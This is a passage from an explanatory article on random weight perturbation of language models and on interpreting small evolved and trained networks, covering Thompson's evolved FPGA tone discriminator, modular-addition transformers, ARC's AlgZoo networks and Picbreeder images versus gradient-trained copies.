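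Voting alone accounts for all of the gain on Countdown. Gan and Isola had also tested voting alone, but the same model scored only 66.8%, hardly more than with a single answer. If the newer figure of 92.0% is right, OLMo could already solve these puzzles more often than its single answers suggested, and neither the random changes nor the selection was necessary.

Selection does matter for weaker models, whose answers are often too unreliable for voting to help much. In the original setting, the 1.5B Qwen model scored 24.9% on Countdown with voting alone, 33.2% with selected weight changes and 40.4% with selected biases.

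### Does the neighbourhood contain anything more?

Weight changes and output biases could reach the same score in different ways, but Dufour and colleagues offer some evidence that they work alike. They used the slopes of the output scores to predict what a weight change would do. With the preceding text held fixed, the prediction matched about 90% of the tokens that changed. Combining both kinds of change also rarely did better than the stronger one alone. The two are not equivalent, though, because a weight change affects the scores differently depending on the question, while a bias is the same for every question. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Their language experiments stop at seven billion weights, and they acknowledge that larger models may show effects that a bias cannot reproduce.

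There is some evidence of such structure. Zhang and colleagues split the best 50 changes into two halves and compared the directions in which each half varied most. These directions overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25 combinations of model and task, although the two halves shared an average direction in only ten. Dufour and colleagues had compared the 50 selected changes in pairs and found them no more alike than random ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison could not have found anything, because in billions of dimensions two random changes are almost perpendicular whether or not they score well.

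They then merged the changes into a single model, giving more weight to those that scored well and agreed with the others. The merged model recovered more than half of RandOpt's gain with one answer per question, so voting cannot explain all of the gain. On Countdown, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 42.3%, compared with 63.6% for the 50 votes. However, this method can repeat the search around the merged model, so its results do not show what a single round can do.

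### Wide and narrow targets

Some models have many improved copies with similar weights, and others have none. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this difference to how precisely a model must be adjusted to bring out a behaviour.

To find the simplest adjustment that works, they first used gradient descent to learn one list of numbers per layer for each task, and added that list to the layer's activations whatever the question was. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, this "shift" raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, reached 74.5%. A fixed shift cannot contain the answers to individual questions, so the unchanged weights must distinguish between questions.

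Gröger and colleagues then stretched, shrank and rotated the trained shifts to measure how much they could alter them before losing half the gain. If a behaviour survives large alterations, a wide range of weight changes can produce it, so a random change is more likely to do so.

To test this, they made 300 random copies of each model at each of several perturbation sizes, kept the best 20 and tested those on 64 new questions. They counted a copy as improved if it gained at least ten percentage points on the new questions and still wrote fluently. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had improved copies. The share of improved copies was 87% for Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 3.5 9B, but only 12% for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and at most 3% for ten of the models. The number of weights alone therefore does not determine how many copies improve.

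They had measured the width of the target for nine other behaviours. The search found at least one improved copy for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the quarter with the widest targets, and for none in the quarter with the narrowest. The three behaviours with the narrowest targets were answering in French, like a pirate and like a grumpy critic. The search failed on these in every model, but trained shifts could partly produce all three, so a failed random search is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

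The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 12 successes among 162 pairs. The paper also measured widths for these nine behaviours but not for GSM8K, so it does not show that width explains the large differences between models there.

### Does selection create the behaviour?

Picking the best of 5,000 copies adds about 12 bits of information, counted the same way as for the evolved Atari networks. Everything else in the selected copy comes from pretraining or the random number generator. Twelve bits are too few to specify how to do arithmetic, so if the copy can do it, the ability almost certainly comes from pretraining. The Atari networks had no pretraining, but they went through hundreds of rounds of selection.

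Fine-tuning can sometimes add to what a model can already do. Gröger and colleagues taught four models several artificial rules for sorting lists of invented words. A fixed shift worked only for rules whose answers could already be read from the unchanged model's activations with a simple formula. One rule that failed this test was to count the vowels and give the remainder after dividing by three. On this rule, the shift scored 36% and 37% in two of the models, compared with 33% for guessing the answer, while a large LoRA reached 52% and 55%. Gan and Isola leave open how far random weight guesses can take a model beyond its existing abilities, and their gains levelled off as they added more copies.

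A selected change may raise the score without much improving the skill the test is supposed to measure. Gan and Isola found that 12.3 percentage points of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K for the 3B Qwen model came from corrected answers, while 19.0 came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected. They also perturbed an image generator and selected for blue pictures. The selected copies made bluer pictures, which requires no new ability to draw.

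In the chemistry task, the model must assign each reaction to one of ten classes. Dufour and colleagues found that selection and voting raised the 1.5B Qwen model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly what it would score by naming the most common class every time.

A copy can also win by luck. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) selected the best of 1,000 randomly changed copies of the same Qwen model on MATH-500, and repeated this five times. On the problems used for selection, the winners averaged 63.3%, against 58.0% for the original model. On new problems they averaged 39.8%, no better than the original's 41.0%.

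Subtracting the original weights from those of a selected copy would not show which of these things had happened. The difference is a list of random numbers that the program drew before it scored any answers, and the same seed would have produced the same list for a chemistry task as for an arithmetic one. To find out what the change does, someone has to run the copy on new questions and look at its answers.

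## An evolved chip and very small networks taken apart

The list of seeds for an evolved Atari network fits on a page, but it expands into four million weights, so the network could be hard to read simply because it is large. Studying smaller systems is a way to check whether size is the reason. The smallest neural network in this section has ten weights, and the evolved circuit has 1,800 bits.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

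In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and can also pass their signals on. Thompson's paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a circuit confined to a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with 18 bits to configure each cell, or 1,800 bits in all. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

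The task would be easy with a clock, but Thompson's circuit had none. Each of its cells reacted within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought a circuit like this could not do the task.

The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each round had four steps.

1. Set up the chip with each string in turn.
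2. Play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measure the output voltage. The score is the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the string with the best score into the next round unchanged.
4. Make the other 49 strings from parents picked by rank, so that the best string has about twice as many offspring as the middle one. Combine two parents in 70% of cases, and flip 2.7 bits per string on average.

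Scoring one circuit took five seconds, so the 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks. In earlier attempts, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, and evolution made no progress. As with the thermostat's count of mistakes, small improvements did not change that score.

The best random circuit put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 rounds, the best circuit more or less copied the input to the output. Later circuits produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By round 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray pulses disappeared around round 4,100.

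To find the parts of the circuit that mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and released a cell if holding it lowered the score. Thirty-two cells had to stay active, and some of them had no path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, but the circuit worked far worse when Thompson held that result constant. He suspected that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

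The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees, centred on 31°C, that had occurred during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the faster tone began to flicker, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the slower tone began to flicker. He also loaded the final 50 strings into a different corner of the same chip. The string that had been best in the original corner lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same type.

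The 1,800 bits therefore do not fully determine what the circuit does. Its behaviour also depends on the silicon, including properties that differ between two chips of the same model. A neural network on an ordinary computer does not depend on the individual chip in this way.

### What a second look explained

Each tone is a series of pulses in which the input stays high for 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz and 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz. Thompson and Paul Layzell later found that the circuit comes to rest within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse and stays at rest until the pulse ends. Its power consumption drops to the idle level, and they detected no activity in any of its loops. When the pulse ends, the circuit oscillates briefly, and within 200 nanoseconds the output has the right value for the pulse's length. Something must therefore keep a trace of that length while the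 circuit is at rest.

They could explain most of what happens after the pulse. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse was, and two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. An early ancestor helped them see this, because its output still showed the two kinds of oscillation directly. The mechanism depends on when signals between the parts arrive. The mysterious unconnected cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the timing.

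Thompson and Layzell could not find out what stores the length of the pulse. The simulated circuit never did the task, and neither did a copy they built from separate small chips. Their best guess was a tiny unintended capacitance that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. But they did learn that the circuit returns to the same resting state during every pulse, so it is very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation, which brief tests could not have shown.

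### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had more success with a small transformer of about 227,000 weights. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. They trained the network by gradient descent on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7.

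Clocks do this kind of addition with 12 in place of 113. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the angles of 10 and 3 on the clock face add up to a full turn plus the angle of 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also places its numbers on circles and adds their angles. It uses five circles, each with its own spacing. On the circle with frequency 14, each number is 14 × 360/113, or 44.6, degrees past the one before. The sum 100 + 20 works out as follows on that circle.

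1. The network's first weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 100 is at A = 140.2 degrees, which gives −0.768 and 0.640. The number 20 is at B = 172.0 degrees, which gives −0.990 and 0.139.
2. The middle of the network combines these according to two identities from trigonometry:

 cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.67

 sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.74

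 These are the cosine and sine of 312.2 degrees, the sum of the two angles.
3. The last weights compare this angle with the angle C of every possible answer:

 score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

 The number 7 is also at 312.2 degrees, so it gets a score of 1, the highest possible.

One circle is not enough to make the answer clear. On this circle, 15 is only 3.2 degrees from 7, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from all five circles, each of which places different numbers close together. The table gives the scores of three possible answers, counting all circles equally, although the real network counts some more than others.

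| Possible answer | Frequency 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### Testing the explanation

A pattern in the weights could be a side effect that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to see whether its behaviour matched their explanation. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the layer between the addition of the angles and the final scores could each be described well by a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

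They then removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Finally, they deleted the ten quantities that carry the cosines and sines, two for each circle, from the activations of the 512 neurons. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

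These tests are good evidence that the network adds angles. But each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero, so it doesn't multiply them together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain the right products of sines and cosines, but didn't explain how the neurons produce them. Their analysis also took a lot of manual effort, and they thought that larger models would need automated methods.

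The network first memorised the training pairs, over about 1,400 passes through them. The circles developed over the next 8,000 passes, while the loss on the training pairs hardly changed, and the network got new pairs right only after that. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, which penalised the larger weights that the memorised answers needed. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, their networks did not learn to add new pairs. In this case, weight decay also led to a method that people could describe.

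### A different method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 instead of 113. An ordinary transformer learned to add angles, a method they call the Clock, but a version with simplified attention learned another method. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each input position contributes to the result. It can multiply, which the Clock requires. In the simplified version, all positions always contribute equally.

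The other method, called the Pizza, also starts with numbers on a circle, then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Here are some midpoints on a clock face, with 12 at 0 degrees and 30 degrees per hour.

| Pair | Sum on the clock | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
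| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

All pairs with a sum of 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, at 15 degrees on one side and 195 on the other. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which is like picking a pair of opposite pizza slices. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values.

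The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because all such pairs have the same midpoint, the centre. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and a network with only one circle often gets these wrong. With only its main circle left, the Pizza network solved 32.8% of all sums. It solved 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six it had learned.

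Both networks got every sum right, so their accuracy does not reveal which method they use. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by how strongly each network favoured the right answer. Under the Pizza method, this score should shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and the simplified network's score did. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

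Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks in between the two designs. More attention led to the Clock and less to the Pizza, though some networks seemed to mix the two. Wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock. Of the one-layer transformers that got every test sum right, only 34% passed the researchers' test for clean circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test is strict, so some of the networks that failed may have had untidy circles. Others arranged their numbers along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

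Later papers find more uniformity. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks of both designs implement the same algorithm, which can be seen by studying all the neurons of one circle together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both methods as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) says the circles appear reliably across studies, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition even in a model that adds numbers shown as images. The disagreement is partly about how detailed a description has to be before two networks count as using different methods. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the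 more detailed description, because the two formulas predict different mistakes.

### Networks with ten, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a set of much smaller networks trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second largest. The neurons in these networks carry their activations over from one step to the next.

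For a list of two numbers, two neurons are enough. ARC built a perfect network of this size by hand. Its neurons, p and q, start at zero and change as follows when the network reads a number x:

new p = max(0, x − p + q)

new q = max(0, −x + p − q)

The first position scores p − q, and the second scores q − p. All ten weights are 1 or −1. Suppose the numbers are 5 and 3. After the 5, p is 5 and q is 0. After the 3, p is 0 and q is 2, so the first position scores −2 and the second scores 2. The network correctly picks the second position, where the 3 is.

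A trained network of the same size makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC wanted to explain this error rate from the weights, without testing the network on examples. The difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs, with coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The signs and relative size of the inputs determine the region. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can go wrong only when the inputs are nearly the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate that closely matches the measured one.

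ARC uses two standards for such explanations. Under the more practical one, an estimate from the weights must be at least as accurate as testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. For a network with ten weights, the estimate is far better, because testing would need tens of thousands of examples to match it.

The other standard, for full understanding, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that was equally likely to go either way, such as whether a weight is positive, adds one bit. Two numbers that agree to one part in 2,000 add about 11. ARC's explanation leaves about 40 bits in total: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four regions without mistakes and 22 for the two close matches. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that went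 into training it, and considers it plausible that this condition is met here. The rule is meant to exclude explanations that merely list everything the network does.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the analysis. Estimating the accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as testing the network. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the network with ten weights.

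The network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which reads lists of ten numbers, is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not been able to explain it as a whole, but could explain five of its neurons, at least approximately. The table shows four of those five as the network reads 3, 5 and 4, using ARC's numbering and rescaled weights.

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
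| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that number. Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest. After the 4, neuron 7 is at 1 and neuron 6 is at 0, so the largest number must be the one that neuron 6 leaves out, the 5. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in its own design. It also had no way to track the errors in its approximations.

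At least two readers have since tried to take the analysis further. One found that a few neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that silencing almost any neuron greatly lowers the accuracy. ARC replied that such patterns would have to be deduced from the weights, not just observed while the network runs. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it.

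Nanda and colleagues applied a looser standard than ARC, so the two results don't show that 432 weights are harder to understand than 227,000. They relied on measurements of the running network, and ARC does not count earlier work on modular addition as full understanding in its sense. The comparison still shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how much of a network people can understand. Modular addition repeats the same few operations on every circle, so one formula covers dozens of neurons. Nobody has found a similarly short description of the 11 remaining neurons in ARC's network.

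### Why so few numbers can be hard to read

One difficulty is that no labels connect the numbers to the task. The transformer that adds stores the number 100 as a list of 128 values, none of them marked as a cosine. Nanda and colleagues found the circles only when they thought to search the lists for repeating waves. Each of Thompson's bits is known to control a particular switch on the chip, but no one can tell from a list of switches which part of the circuit measures a pulse.

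The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. In ARC's hand-built network, swapping p and q changes the sign of six of the ten weights but leaves all the answers the same. This makes it hard to reuse an explanation, since neuron 4 in a second training run may have nothing to do with neuron 4 in the first. A single network is no harder to read, because one order is as good as another.

A neuron can also take part in representing several features at once, which researchers call superposition. Suppose an image network has only two neurons to record whether a photo contains a cat, a car or a boat, and their activations can be negative:

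first neuron = cat − 0.5 × car − 0.5 × boat

second neuron = 0.87 × car − 0.87 × boat

Each word stands for 1 if the thing is in the photo and 0 if it isn't. A photo of a car gives −0.5 and 0.87, and a photo of a boat gives −0.5 and −0.87. The next layer can tell all three things apart by using both neurons, but someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell a car from a boat. This arrangement uses one fewer neuron and works well as long as the three rarely appear together. If a photo contains all three, both neurons are at zero, just as they are when it contains none of them. The transformer that adds was easier to read partly because most of its neurons were used for only one circle.

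Some mechanisms work only through several parts acting together, so tests on one part at a time can miss them. In ARC's network with 432 weights, the largest number so far is the sum of neurons 2 and 4 (3, then 5, then 5 again in the table), and none of the explained neurons holds it alone. Thompson found that holding certain cells in one corner of his circuit constant made no measurable difference, but by the time he had done this to all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* describes a similar result for a network with a single hidden neuron, where silencing one element at a time led to a wrong account of how the network works. Testing combinations of parts is safer, but 32 cells have more than four billion possible combinations.

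Developers can try to reduce these problems during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which the training program forces most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and OpenAI argues that this makes the computations substantially easier to separate.

### Does training find simple methods?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024) that people should not expect to find an explanation in most cases. He proposes that training picks out some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building orderly mechanisms. He bases this on what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many processes there is no shorter way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step.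 He thinks people may be able to explain limited parts of trained systems, but not how they work in general.

Wolfram's evidence comes from systems even simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells that starts with a single black cell in the top row. One of two fixed rules determines the colour of each cell in later rows from the row above. Wolfram wanted a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 rows. His program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change if the result was no worse. Different runs found different solutions, most of them complicated patterns with no visible plan. Wolfram knew how to get the same result by using the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but random changes normally missed that solution. The same procedure trained a grid to compute a simple mathematical function, again without any mechanism he could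 identify.

The transformer that adds is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, because training reached a method with a short description that nobody had specified. Wolfram's argument leaves room for exceptions, and the differences between the two experiments suggest when to expect them. Modular addition has a regular structure that holds for every pair of numbers, and the network could do well on new pairs only by using it. Wolfram's program only had to produce a pattern that lasted 50 rows, so there were no new cases to generalise to. It also had no counterpart to weight decay, so once a complicated pattern met the target, nothing pushed it towards a simpler one.

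A system that seems to have no simple description may have one that nobody has found. Wolfram judged his grids largely by looking at pictures. A picture of the transformer's 227,000 weights would not have shown that it adds angles. Researchers needed a Fourier transform, the standard method for finding waves in data, to find the circles.

ARC's networks give each side some support. On the tasks done by the networks with ten and 32 weights, hand-built networks are more accurate than the trained ones, so here too training did not produce a neat solution that people could find. But in the network with ten weights, the trained solution was close to the neat one. In the network with 432 weights, five neurons follow simple rules, and nobody yet knows whether the other 11 follow rules that are harder to spot or have no simpler description than their weights.

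## The same picture from an evolved and a gradient-trained network

The networks that added numbers by the Clock and Pizza methods had different wiring, which may be why they used different methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks with the same wiring and almost exactly the same output. People bred one network in each pair by choosing among mutated pictures, and gradient descent trained the other to copy its picture. In the bred networks, some single weights control a feature we can name, such as how far a skull's mouth is open. In the copies, changing one weight distorts the picture or alters several features at once.

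### Networks that draw

Each of these networks draws only one picture. It takes in a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. A program draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel, or 65,536 times for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Researchers call this kind of network a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN.

The neurons pass their sums through several different functions. Some use a sine wave, which produces stripes, and others use a bell-shaped curve, which produces symmetric shapes. For example, a neuron that computes

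g = 2e^(−x²) − 1

gives 0.56 at x = 0.5 and also at x = −0.5. If the later neurons receive x only through g, whatever they draw is the same on the left and on the right.

The picture shows the network's output for every position, so it is a complete record of what the network does. One can also make a picture of a single neuron's activation at every position. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to record its outputs or activations for all of them.

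### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred such pictures. It showed 15 at a time, and the visitor picked one or more. The program then combined the networks behind them if there were several, mutated the result, and showed 15 new pictures. It used a version of NEAT, so the networks grew as they evolved. Visitors could publish a picture for other people to continue from. Some visitors had a goal in mind, but they didn't all work toward a common one.

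The skull appeared after 74 rounds. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) reports that its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between rounds 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it. The final network had 57 connections.

### Two skulls

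Gradient descent works best on networks with regular layers, so Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the evolved network. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that copy the number forward, which changed the layout but not the computation. They then replaced all the weights with random values and trained the network for 100,000 steps to match the colour of the evolved skull at every pixel. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

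The individual neurons' pictures look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons produce the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Many neurons only repeat the pictures of earlier ones, and the network contains just 24 distinct pictures. In the gradient-trained copy, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks full of fine detail, and the two halves match only in the final output.

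Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face in order. In the copy, every weight produces meaningless distortions. They did the same with an apple and a butterfly from Picbreeder. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem from side to side. In the copy, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

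They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and published the full set. They judged the results by eye and examined only three of the thousands of interesting pictures on Picbreeder. However, they cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and others that had found such orderly weights to be common there.

Even the complete output of a network therefore does not determine its internal structure. The copy matched the original at every pixel it trained on, so no test on those pixels could have revealed the difference, but changing the weights did. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two systems match in every observation but respond differently to interventions.

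The evolved skull network is readable only in a limited sense. People found the weight that controls the mouth by varying the weights and watching the picture, not by reading the numbers. The effects were simple enough to describe in words.

### Unified and factored, fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues describe the evolved networks as having a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network represents each idea once and reuses it, and factored because the network keeps independent features separate. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, in which one idea is split into several disconnected pieces and features that should be independent affect each other.

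Two ways of drawing a pair of eyes illustrate the first contrast. Suppose one network has a neuron that draws a dark spot wherever g, the symmetric quantity from above, is close to 0.56. This produces eyes at 0.5 and −0.5, and lowering the 0.56 to 0.40 moves them to about 0.6 and −0.6. Another network could draw the same eyes with two separate neurons, one for each eye, so that changing either neuron moves only one eye. The second network is fractured because it represents the position of the eyes twice.

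For entanglement, suppose that one neuron's picture is p = eyes + mouth, another's is q = eyes − mouth, and the output is

2p − q = eyes + 3 × mouth.

Raising the output weight of 2 to 2.5 gives 1.5 × eyes + 3.5 × mouth, so both features become stronger. Neither of the two output weights can change the eyes alone.

In the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. They expect these to make it harder for networks to generalise, produce new ideas and keep learning. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), again compares Picbreeder networks with gradient-trained copies and argues that networks with unified, factored representations are less prone to losing what they have learned.

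### Could the copy be orderly in some other way?

One objection is that the network in the entangled example is orderly, but its features do not line up with its neurons. Half the sum of p and q gives a picture of the eyes alone, and half their difference gives the mouth. The network that copies the skull could be orderly in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues looked for such hidden order with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most. These looked slightly more orderly than the single neurons, but nothing like the evolved network. The researchers also changed whole groups of weights in random directions. If the copy were a mixed-up version of the evolved network, random changes should affect both skulls similarly. But the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the copy broke up into meaningless distortions. This test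 gives better evidence than the first, which tried only one of many possible ways to recombine the neurons.

Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder in networks they trained using only standard neurons, which replace negative sums with zero, so the unusual mixture of functions was not the cause either.

A difference in the number of active connections is harder to rule out. The rearranged network has a weight for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and most of these must be zero in the evolved version, which originally had only 57 connections. Gradient descent started with random values for all the weights, and its loss measured only the error in the colours, so it did not penalise unneeded connections. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the original, sparser wiring, but all three attempts got stuck before the network could draw the skull.

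### What made the evolved networks readable?

In Picbreeder, unlike in the basic breeding loop, people did the selecting, there was no fixed target, and the wiring grew. The contrast therefore does not show that random changes produce readable networks. The most direct test would be to train the rearranged network towards the finished skull by random changes and automatic selection, but Kumar and colleagues did not do this. Given Whitelam's proof, such a run would probably end in a similar patchwork if the changes were small.

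Woolley and Stanley had run a related test in 2011. They used Picbreeder's own mutation program but replaced the visitors with a formula that scored each picture by its similarity to a target people had already bred. Each round had 150 networks instead of 15, and each run could last up to 30,000 rounds. The table compares the original discoveries with 20 runs per target. The last two columns cover successful runs only.

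| Target | Rounds on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Successful runs | Median rounds | Average connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 | 965 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 2,320 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the route taken to each picture. A program that rewards similarity to a skull discards a doughnut, because the two look nothing alike. It rewards small local improvements instead, each of which adds another patch to the network. On this view, random changes and growing wiring were not enough to produce compact networks, because these runs had both.

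The experiment is less conclusive about readability. Woolley and Stanley measured the size of the networks but did not test what single weights control. In the 60 runs they illustrate, the final networks had between 15 and 34 connections regardless of the target, so some of the extra size on the simple targets may come from how the program usually grows networks. The networks that failed to draw the skull had 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original skull network. Reproducing a particular picture is also harder than finding an interesting one, and people chose the skull as a target only after it had turned up.

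Visitors to Picbreeder chose among 15 mutated copies in every round without seeing the wiring, so they cannot have selected for readable weights directly. If nearly all mutations spoiled a picture, visitors had little to choose from, but a picture whose mutations gave new and attractive variants could have many descendants. Kumar and colleagues think this favoured networks in which small changes have orderly effects. People also tend to like symmetry, and once they had chosen it, later features were built on top of it. Gradient descent, by contrast, worked on both halves of the finished skull at once.

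Researchers have also replaced the human visitors with AI agents that can look at pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) examined a skull that these agents bred without a fixed target. Changing the network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, places this skull between the gradient-trained one and the one that people bred. Although this is only one skull, the result suggests that searching without a target helps and that human choices add something.

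### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Gradient descent can also produce orderly networks, such as the transformer that adds angles. Kumar and colleagues attribute the patchwork only to the conventional use of gradient descent, on a fixed network with a single target. Later work has found ways to train more orderly drawing networks with it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts if the number of layers and connections falls within a narrow range.

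Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. Their team includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also worked on the original comparison. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that tries to compress the picture of each neuron into two numbers and then redraw it. The drawing network has to keep this loss small:

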